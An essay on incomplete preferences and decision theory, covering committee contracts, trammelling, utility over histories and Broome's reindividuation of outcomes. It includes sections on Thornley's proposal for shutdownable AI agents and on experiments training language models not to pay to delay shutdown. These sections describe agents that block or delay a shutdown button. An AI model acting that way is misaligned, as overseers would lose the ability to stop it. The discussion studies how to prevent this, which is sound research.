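A committee that needs unanimous consent never trades in circles, but it can miss a gain that requires two trades. In 2019 John Wentworth proposed such committees as a model of agents with preferential gaps, and he didn't consider these missed gains a flaw. The AI researcher Nate Soares later persuaded him that he was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a committee with gaps has a reason to sign a contract that fills those gaps.

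### The contract

David and John have to share a pizza, and each can veto any trade that gives him a pizza he likes less.

| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about how anchovy compares with each, so the committee has two gaps.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to hold a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. John would veto the first trade and David the second, leaving them with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they agreed to accept both trades before knowing which pizza they would hold, they would get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. This would raise David's expected utility from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

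This simple contract fails if the second situation is much more likely than the first. At odds of 1 to 3, accepting both trades would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would lose anchovy more often than he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto in the second situation with probability one third, the committee gains anchovy a quarter of the time and loses it a quarter of the time (a third of three quarters). Anchovy is then as common as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's expected utility rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

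The same method works whenever a committee prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. The members agree to rank C above A with one probability and B above C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it less common, so the members can balance the two to keep C's frequency fixed while B replaces some of A. Another contract would help as long as the committee's ranking contains this pattern of strong incompleteness, so the process can stop only when the pattern is gone. A ranking without the pattern has a utility function. An agent without members could get the same result by committing in advance or changing its own preferences.

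### What the contract requires

The pizza case has the same form as the puzzle about the two boxes holding an egg and an album.

| | They hold mushroom and can have anchovy | They hold anchovy and can have pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | mushroom | anchovy |
| With the contract | anchovy | pepperoni |

In both situations, the committee has no preference between the results. But the contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so stochastic dominance requires the committee to sign. David and John can each use their own utilities to confirm that the contract is a gain. An agent with the same missing preferences but no members has to sign only if it accepts a principle such as stochastic dominance. Someone who thinks the agent may take either box can say that it may also refuse the contract.

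Even an agent that accepts the principle has more than one way to avoid the loss. With equal odds, it has four plans.

| Plan | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept both trades | 2.5 | 2 |

Refusing both is the only plan that is worse than another on both scales. An agent that compares whole plans in advance can reject it and pick any of the others, as long as it remembers which it picked. Each remaining plan is also the best choice under some completion of the committee's ranking. Accepting only anchovy, for example, fits a ranking with anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom last. An observer who saw the agent follow one of these plans could therefore describe the agent as having no gaps in its preferences.

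Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their argument, including that it requires David and John to agree about the odds. Suppose David thinks the pepperoni offer is three times as likely as the anchovy offer, and John thinks the reverse. Whatever probabilities the contract specifies for the two trades, at least one of the men will expect to be no better off. They could still bet against each other, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the argument.

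The contract also has to be enforceable, because once the committee holds mushroom and is offered anchovy, John knows he is about to lose out and would want his veto back.

The most awkward assumption is that David and John look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the pizza in front of them when they trade. If they also looked ahead while trading, they might want mushroom just because many vegetarians would exchange a sausage pizza for it. The value of mushroom would then fall as trading time ran out, and the contract would have to specify a policy for each moment instead of one fixed ranking of pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this combination can be realistic, because a designer, evolution or a training process might look ahead when shaping an agent that doesn't.

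### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley thinks the contract argument refutes only one way of choosing with missing preferences, which is to refuse every trade that some member dislikes. An agent that knows its future offers can instead compare whole series of trades, so it gets the pepperoni without ranking anchovy.

If the agent doesn't know about the later offer, it may fail to get the pepperoni. But it won't know that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley concludes that the contract argument applies mainly to a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent.

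Even such a designer may gain nothing by filling a gap. Suppose a short-sighted agent is equally likely to face two problems, both starting with a choice between A and B. In the first, choosing B would let it go on to A+. In the second, choosing A would let it go on to B+. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of following a dominated strategy is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so making it always choose A or always choose B changes nothing. If the first problem had a 60% chance of occurring, always choosing B would reduce the risk to 40%, but giving the agent foresight would remove it.

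Wentworth answered that real agents can look ahead without knowing which trades they will get, and that small decision trees hide this difficulty. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain offer as a gamble. If exchanging A for B has some chance of leading to A+, the agent compares A with a gamble between B and A+. The agent may have no preference between A and this gamble, and then keeping A is not a dominated strategy.

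This answers the charge of irrationality, but the pizza contract shows that an agent can still gain by settling on a plan beforehand. If it waits to choose until it knows its situation, it may refuse both trades and do worse than it would have with a plan.

### Trammelling

An agent that avoids losses by remembering what it gave up may gradually lose its freedom to choose, a process called trammelling. Each time a traveller who follows Thornley's policy turns down a holiday, she rules out every worse version of it. After thousands of such decisions, she might choose between almost any two holidays as if she ranked them.

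*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that missing preferences do not get filled in over time if an agent follows dynamic strong maximality and knows its possible future choices, or at least their probabilities. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but both destinations were acceptable when it set off. A plan also covers every contingency, so any later choice that looks forced was already part of the plan the agent freely picked.

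This reasoning doesn't cover offers the agent never imagined. For these, Petersen considers an extended rule, under which the agent never takes something worse than what it knew it could have had. If an unexpected offer only adds new routes to the same outcomes, the agent can still choose any outcome that was acceptable at the start. But new outcomes can restrict its choices. Suppose the traveller chooses the diving trip over the safari plus $50, expecting the choice to be final. If someone then offers her the safari without the money, she must refuse under this rule because she could have had the safari plus $50, even though she doesn't rank the safari alone against the diving trip.

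Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go when chance plays no part. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent will then always be free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. The best option in each class stays available because the rule forbids an option only after the agent has passed up a better one. The traveller could always choose between the best safari and the best diving trip, however many inferior versions she had turned down.

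Many rankings do not divide up like this. The agent that prefers both pepperoni and mushroom to plain cheese can compare each of them with cheese but not with each other, so its pizzas cannot be sorted this way. The guarantee also covers only the best options, so Petersen's theorem would still hold if an agent came to treat most of its unranked pairs as if they were ranked.

### Completion at the start

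In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen had merely moved the trammelling to the beginning. He argued that the agent picks one of several acceptable plans and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan, even if its pick couldn't be known in advance.

Petersen replied that a single choice does not reveal a complete ranking. An agent that picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same menu again, so we cannot infer that it prefers B to A+. We also cannot treat the two as tied, because the agent might fail the sweetening test, meaning that a slight improvement to one option might not make the agent prefer it to the other.

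Both points are sound, but they apply to different kinds of evidence. Someone who watches an agent carry out one plan can always find a completion that fits, as the four pizza plans illustrate. But if they could restart the agent many times, or offer it slightly improved options, they would find that no single completion predicted everything it did. Whether the missing preferences matter therefore depends on what we want the agent to do.

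### Gaps as a way to keep agents shutdownable

Wentworth returned to the subject after Thornley entered a research competition with a proposal for AI systems that would not resist being switched off. Thornley had proved a theorem about agents that can give something up to influence a shutdown button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem's assumptions, which include transitive preferences, planning by backward induction, and indifference to tampering with the button except for its results. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing, and if it prefers what would happen after the pressing, it will try to cause it.

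An agent with complete preferences can avoid both only when the two prospects are exactly tied, and any slight improvement to one of them breaks the tie, whereas a missing preference can remain after such an improvement. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent could prefer a good speech to a bad one if it would shut down at the same time in both cases, but it would have no preference between any trajectory that ends today and any that ends tomorrow.

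Thornley proves that this condition, together with others, implies a second one called Neutrality. A neutral agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different shutdown times.

| Action | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort delaying shutdown | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

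An agent that maximised its expected score would delay shutdown, but a neutral agent would not change the timing, because delaying produces a worse speech at each shutdown time.

Trammelling could ruin this proposal. Wentworth worried that the agent would pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed and would then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen answered that Thornley's other conditions are meant to prevent this, and that the gap is needed only so that the agent doesn't mind shifts in probability between shutdown times. Their exchange made it clearer that a shutdownable agent has to refuse to give anything up for such a shift in either direction, while still giving things up for improvements that leave the shutdown time alone. His bounds made Petersen optimistic, but he had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with all of Thornley's conditions.

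Another reader pointed out that avoiding losses can require an agent to trade between options it has no preference between. An agent might be able to go from A to B and then from B to A+, where A and A+ are outcomes with the button unpressed and B is one with it pressed. If it refuses, it misses a sure gain, but if it accepts, it has acted to get the button pressed. Thornley's proposal partly avoids this because its options are whole trajectories, so a temporary pause followed by more work is one trajectory with one final length. What counts as shutting down would then matter a great deal.

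Thornley has acknowledged a more direct threat. An agent usually has a reason to keep its preferences, because with different ones it would make choices that it now considers worse. But if it filled a gap between A and B by coming to prefer B, it would choose B, which it already regards as acceptable. So it may not resist changes that fill its gaps, even if it has no reason to seek them. Thornley considered training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, but said he would not want to rely on this.

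Thorstad questions whether the proposal is worth its drawbacks. He compares Thornley's agents with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep running and still stop when asked, so the theorem doesn't show that shutdown is a problem without further assumptions about how the agent regards human wishes.

He also objects that an agent indifferent to how long it runs will waste opportunities. If pressing a button would give it three more steps to collect coins, it would press the button only half the time, however many coins were within reach. The agent does lose opportunities this way when it can fix its own shutdown time with certainty. When the timing is uncertain, Thornley expects the agent to behave like someone who is sure that nothing she does will affect when she dies, but who still has plenty of reason to work well.

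### How complete are language models' preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported the most influential measurements in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. Larger models chose more consistently, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

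Mazeika and colleagues also reported that preferences became more complete as models scaled up. As a proxy for completeness, they used decisiveness, meaning how consistently a model picked the same option when they reworded the question or swapped the order of the options. Decisiveness is a poor measure of whether preferences are missing. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences but would be as indecisive as possible, and an agent with many missing preferences would look perfectly decisive if it had a fixed rule for choosing in those cases.

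Allowing a neutral answer can change the results. From forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, and a five-point scale, which had a neutral midpoint. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again ranked countries, but on the five-point scale it consistently valued lives equally, whatever the nationality.

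Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Leaving those comparisons out made the models' stated rankings of values better match the rankings implied by their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few firm choices were left for ranking the values.

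Forced choices therefore hide much of people's reluctance to choose, but that reluctance may not come from missing preferences. An answer of "equal preference" suggests a tie, and "depends" is a sensible reply to a vague question, such as whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, even for someone who would rank every detailed case. The researchers would have needed a sweetening test, which checks whether slightly improving one option settles the choice, to find missing preferences.

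A model might also fill the gaps in its preferences differently each time it answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests a statistical model of roughly this kind, in which each answer comes from one of several complete rankings, picked at random, with some noise added. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required the equivalent of nearly five. Answers collected from many people required between two and three. Requiring several rankings could mean that a model keeps changing how it fills its gaps, but it could also reflect uncertainty about facts. Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which isotope has the longer half-life also required more than four rankings, and there it was presumably just unsure of the facts.

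Language models also tend to fill gaps in other people's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a person's partial ranking and asked about pairs that the ranking left open. In one of its tests, which used bundles of goods, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they answered every matching question correctly when the ranking settled the answer. Putting the ranking into ordinary language didn't help.

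The preferences that models supply may not even be consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about what a person would want, such as how much she would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. An assistant that relied on these answers could act on preferences that the person never had and that no consistent person could have.

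### Training gaps into agents

Thornley's proposal needs agents that lack preferences between particular options, so researchers have tried to train them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues began with simple agents that collected coins in a small grid (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to neural networks in many grids and to language models (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026).

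The training makes an agent repeat the same task, usually 32 times, and pays less for trajectory lengths that it has already chosen often. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a trajectory of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent is in round 5. If it has chosen the short trajectory all four times, the formula multiplies the reward for another short one by 0.81 and the reward for a long one by about 1.23. The agent can't remember its earlier rounds, so it cannot simply alternate. The best it can do is choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

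Dividing by m also removes any advantage from the longer trajectory's extra coins, which matters for telling missing preferences from indifference. In an early experiment with a language model, Cullen and colleagues varied the coin values at random, and the trained model still chose each length about half the time. A model with transitive preferences that was indifferent between the lengths at one set of values would have changed its choice when the values changed.

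A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen chose the longer trajectory 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. After training on 2,048 prompts, both models chose the longer trajectory about half the time on new kinds of tasks, and almost always took the better option of whichever length they chose.

The researchers then gave the models 500 decisions like the one about the mayor's speech, in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each shutdown time. The training had included no gambles of this kind.

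| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

The models did not just become more random, since that would have moved Llama's 42% towards 50%. But a model that still pays to delay shutdown 30% of the time does not satisfy Neutrality, which requires an agent to refuse every time. Such a model has no preference for leaving the timing alone, because the researchers count an agent as preferring one option to another only if it always chooses the first.

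The two models also differed in control tests where influencing shutdown improved the score at every shutdown time. The trained Qwen tended to choose to influence shutdown, as Thornley's theory predicts. The trained Llama still tended to avoid doing so, so it seems to have learned, in part, to avoid the option that mentions changing the shutdown time. Both models made each decision separately, with no record of earlier refusals, so the tests could not detect trammelling.

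## How much a utility function says when histories count as outcomes

Thornley's agents have preferences between trajectories, which are whole histories. We can treat histories as outcomes for any agent. A utility function is then very easy to find, because whatever the agent does, some function over histories assigns the highest value to exactly that behavior.

### A robot that only twitches

Suppose a robot can twitch or keep still at each of three steps, and it always twitches. There are eight possible histories. If a utility function assigns 1 to the history with three twitches and 0 to the other seven, the robot maximises it.

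The construction also works when chance affects what happens. We assign utility 1 to every history in which each of the robot's acts is the one its program selects at that point, and 0 to the rest. The robot then gets utility 1 whatever happens around it, so no other way of behaving has a higher expected utility.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used the example of a twitching robot to argue that an agent can maximise expected utility without having goals in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts restates his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Its *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that any history of behaviour can be consistent, because the agent might rank that history above all others.

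Consistency conditions such as the weak axiom compare choices from different menus. If outcomes are whole histories, everything the robot does is one choice from one menu of eight histories, and a single choice cannot be inconsistent. Restarting the robot in other settings would add choices from other menus, but these cannot conflict either if a history includes every option the robot had, because then no two settings share a history.

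*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object in the universe maximises some utility function, namely the one that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes and 0 to anything else. It argues that we should ask when it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximiser, and that anything that meets this test will at least seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. For example, if we know that a strong chess program plays to win, we can predict that it will beat us without being able to predict its moves. But we have to know that the robot will twitch before we can write down its utility function. This is why Bales thinks that calling a system a utility maximiser tells us little until we know something about its goals.

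### Declining the largest slice

Economists had a similar problem with choices that depend on the menu. Amartya Sen imagined a guest who wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one. Her choices violate alpha, because she picks the medium slice from all three but rejects it when the large one is removed.

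Suppose another guest makes the same choices but wants as much cake as possible. He has made a mistake both times. The two guests have identical choice functions, so we cannot tell from those functions that she did what she wanted and he did not. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argues that we cannot determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

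One could answer that we have described the polite guest's options badly. To her, taking a medium slice and leaving a larger one on the plate is different from taking a medium slice that is the largest available. If we treat these as separate options, a utility function fits her choices. It assigns each slice a utility equal to its size, except that the largest slice on any plate gets 0.

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) develops a general version of this repair and argues that Sen's point still holds. In its framework, taking the same thing from two different menus counts as the same option unless the menus differ in a feature that the chooser's criterion refers to. For the cake, that feature is whether a larger slice is available. For another of Sen's guests, who won't take the only apple from a tray of pears, it is whether there is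 a second apple. We have to know what the guests are trying to do before we can say which features matter.

Not every case of this kind requires new outcomes. In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an invitation to have coffee with a man she has just met. He then mentions that they could also smoke marijuana together, and she decides to go home. As with the diner who learns that the restaurant serves frogs' legs, the extra option gives her information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that she could say she cares about what sort of person she has coffee with, without mentioning the menu. The polite guest would have to mention it, because whether a slice is the largest depends on what else is on the plate.

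In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), Sen accepts that economists still have practical reasons to use consistency conditions, but holds that any defence of them has to refer to something external.

### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome asked how far this kind of redescription may go. His example is Maurice, who makes three choices.

| Options | Choice | Reason |
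|---|---|---|
| home or Rome | home | visiting cities bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | mountaineering frightens him |
| mountaineering or home | mountaineering | staying at home would be cowardly |

His preferences form a cycle, but his reasons make sense. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because going to Rome is a cultured thing to do. The cycle disappears if we divide staying at home into two outcomes. He prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to "home, having turned down mountaineering".

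We can remove any other cycle in the same way, so the requirement of transitivity no longer rules out any preferences. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. If we count "Fiat when the alternative was Volkswagen" as a separate outcome, his preferences become transitive too.

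Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, Maurice may divide staying at home into two outcomes. Herb has no such reason, since the shares he turned down don't affect what his Fiat shares will earn. Another version of Broome's rule lets people draw any distinctions they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes when no difference between them could justify a preference. Herb would then have to be indifferent between the two Fiat outcomes, and his preferences would again form a cycle.

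This rule restores some force to transitivity, but only if we also judge which preferences are reasonable. Broome used it against the view, inspired by David Hume, that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent with one another. On that view, it is not irrational in itself for Herb to care which shares he turned down.

The rule can also be hard to apply. Filipović imagines that Maurice goes mountaineering for a different reason. If he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly justifies counting the evening as a new outcome, we need to know whether it is rational for him to prefer one evening at home to the other, which is what we hoped the rule would help us work out.

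Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, would leave the description to the agent. He argues that decision theory already assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and he would use a separate theory to judge whether that description is legitimate. Filipović objects that until someone supplies this theory, Herb passes, because he cares a great deal about which shares he turned down.

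James Dreier proposed a test that doesn't require judging anyone's reasons. If Maurice's four outcomes are in a transitive order, he must prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering means turning mountaineering down. But he can imagine it by asking himself whether he would rather stay at home than go mountaineering if staying were not cowardly. If he would not, his preferences are intransitive after all.

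Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same cycle for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home in any circumstances, in which case she would fail the test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. I think this only shows that we asked her the wrong question. She regards Rome as two outcomes, so we should ask whether she prefers "Rome, having turned down mountaineering" to staying at home.

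Filipović's objection to the test is more serious. Herb can have suitable imaginary preferences too, in which case he passes. A person can fail the test by giving inconsistent answers about imaginary choices, but no record of real choices could fail it.

### A traveller who remembers

The traveller who follows Thornley's policy never chooses a holiday worse than one she has turned down. She has no utility function over holidays because she doesn't rank the diving trip against the safaris, but we can give her one over histories by assigning 1 to every history her policy permits.

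| History | Does her policy permit it? | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| holds the safari with $50 and keeps it | yes | 1 |
| exchanges it for the diving trip and keeps that | yes | 1 |
| exchanges it for the diving trip, then takes the safari without the money | no | 0 |
| wins the diving trip in a raffle and keeps it | yes | 1 |
| wins the diving trip in a raffle, then takes the safari without the money | yes | 1 |

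Suppose she has given up the safari with $50 and now holds a diving ticket, and somebody offers her the safari without the money. The function correctly predicts that she will refuse, but only because we used her policy to fill in the table. If she is instead offered a safari with a $50 fee, the table has no entry for it. We can still predict that she will refuse from her policy and her incomplete ranking of holidays alone, because she prefers the safari with $50 that she gave up. We could extend the function to make the same prediction by giving 0 to every history that ends with something worse than what she turned down, but this would just write her policy in numbers.

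The function also hasn't filled the gaps in her preferences. Suppose we also assign 1 to the history in which she starts with the safari and $100 of spending money and keeps them. She strictly prefers that history to keeping the safari with $50, so equal numbers misrepresent her preferences. If we raise the number for keeping the $100 safari, it will also exceed the number for exchanging the $50 safari for the diving trip, and she may not rank those two histories. The function describes what she may do, but her preferences between histories can have the same gaps as her preferences between holidays.

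### Utility without unlimited resources

If a utility function can depend on actions or histories, maximising it does not necessarily mean gathering as many resources as possible. People who worry about advanced AI sometimes argue that capable systems will avoid exploitable losses, so they will maximise utility, and so they will gather as many resources as they can, since resources help with almost any goal. The final inference fails for utility functions of this kind.

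Suppose the twitching robot could run for ten steps, but somebody will unplug it after the third unless it spends the second step blocking the socket. If its utility is the number of times it twitches, it should block the socket, because it will then twitch nine times instead of three. If its utility is 1 for any history in which it twitches whenever it has power, and 0 otherwise, it should twitch three times and let the person unplug it. Constant twitching maximises both functions when nobody interferes, so we could not tell by watching an undisturbed robot which function, if either, would predict its response to the threat.

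A more useful agent can have a utility function of this kind. Imagine a trading program that does whatever a profit-maximising trader would do when that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. We assign 1 to histories in which it always follows this rule and 0 to all others. More money cannot raise its score above 1, and a single illegal trade would reduce its score to 0, however much it earned. If the program instead scored a point for each decision that followed the rule, an illegal trade could raise its total by keeping it running long enough to score more points later.

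These examples show that such agents are possible, but not that anybody will build them. Measuring a trader's profit is usually easier than checking whether every trade was legal, so developers may find it easier to reward results. Training that rewards results will also penalise an agent for going round in circles, even if the agent would have valued the journey. These points about training are a good reason to expect some AI systems to care mainly about results, but that expectation does not follow from consistency.

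### What a fixed list of options rules out

One reader of Wentworth's work on committees worried that if everything has a utility function, talking about utility functions may not be useful. Wentworth replied that the absence of cycles is a major constraint on behaviour. He is right as long as we fix the options before we look at the choices. If an agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, we can count the possible patterns of preference and see how many contain no cycle.

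| Number of options | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 |

With ten options, only about one in ten million patterns of choices fits a utility function, so an agent that chose at random would almost certainly contradict itself.

The constraint disappears if we divide the options finely enough. Separating Maurice's three options by what he turned down gives six outcomes. Each appears in only one of his three choices, so none of the eight possible patterns of choice contains a cycle. Wentworth's method of splitting states by history until preferences no longer depend on the path can produce a division this fine.

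Whether a series of trades is a money pump also depends on how we describe the outcomes. The new member of staff who paid the dean $60 ended up with the contract she started with. If we count only contracts and dollars, she lost $60. If she enjoyed holding each contract in turn, she may have got what she paid for, like someone who flies to Rome and back and ends up at home with less money. Filipović notes that we cannot use money-pump arguments to decide which description is right unless we assume that outcomes are goods people can exchange.

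Even a much weaker standard than transitivity needs a fixed list of outcomes. *Rational choice* calls an agent's choices rational if every outcome it might reach through a series of decisions is one it would have accepted when choosing among all the possible outcomes at once. Somebody who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples can meet this standard, for example if she would accept any of the three when all are available. A party guest fails it if she would choose one glass of wine from the options of none, one or two, but always takes the larger of any two amounts. If the host offers her one glass and then another, she will end up with none or two.

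She could reply that one glass with a second on offer is a different outcome from one glass chosen from the full list, and that she never wanted the former. If we accept this, her choices are consistent. Consistency constrains choice only once we have fixed how to describe the options, and we have to get that description from somewhere else, such as what she cares about when she drinks.
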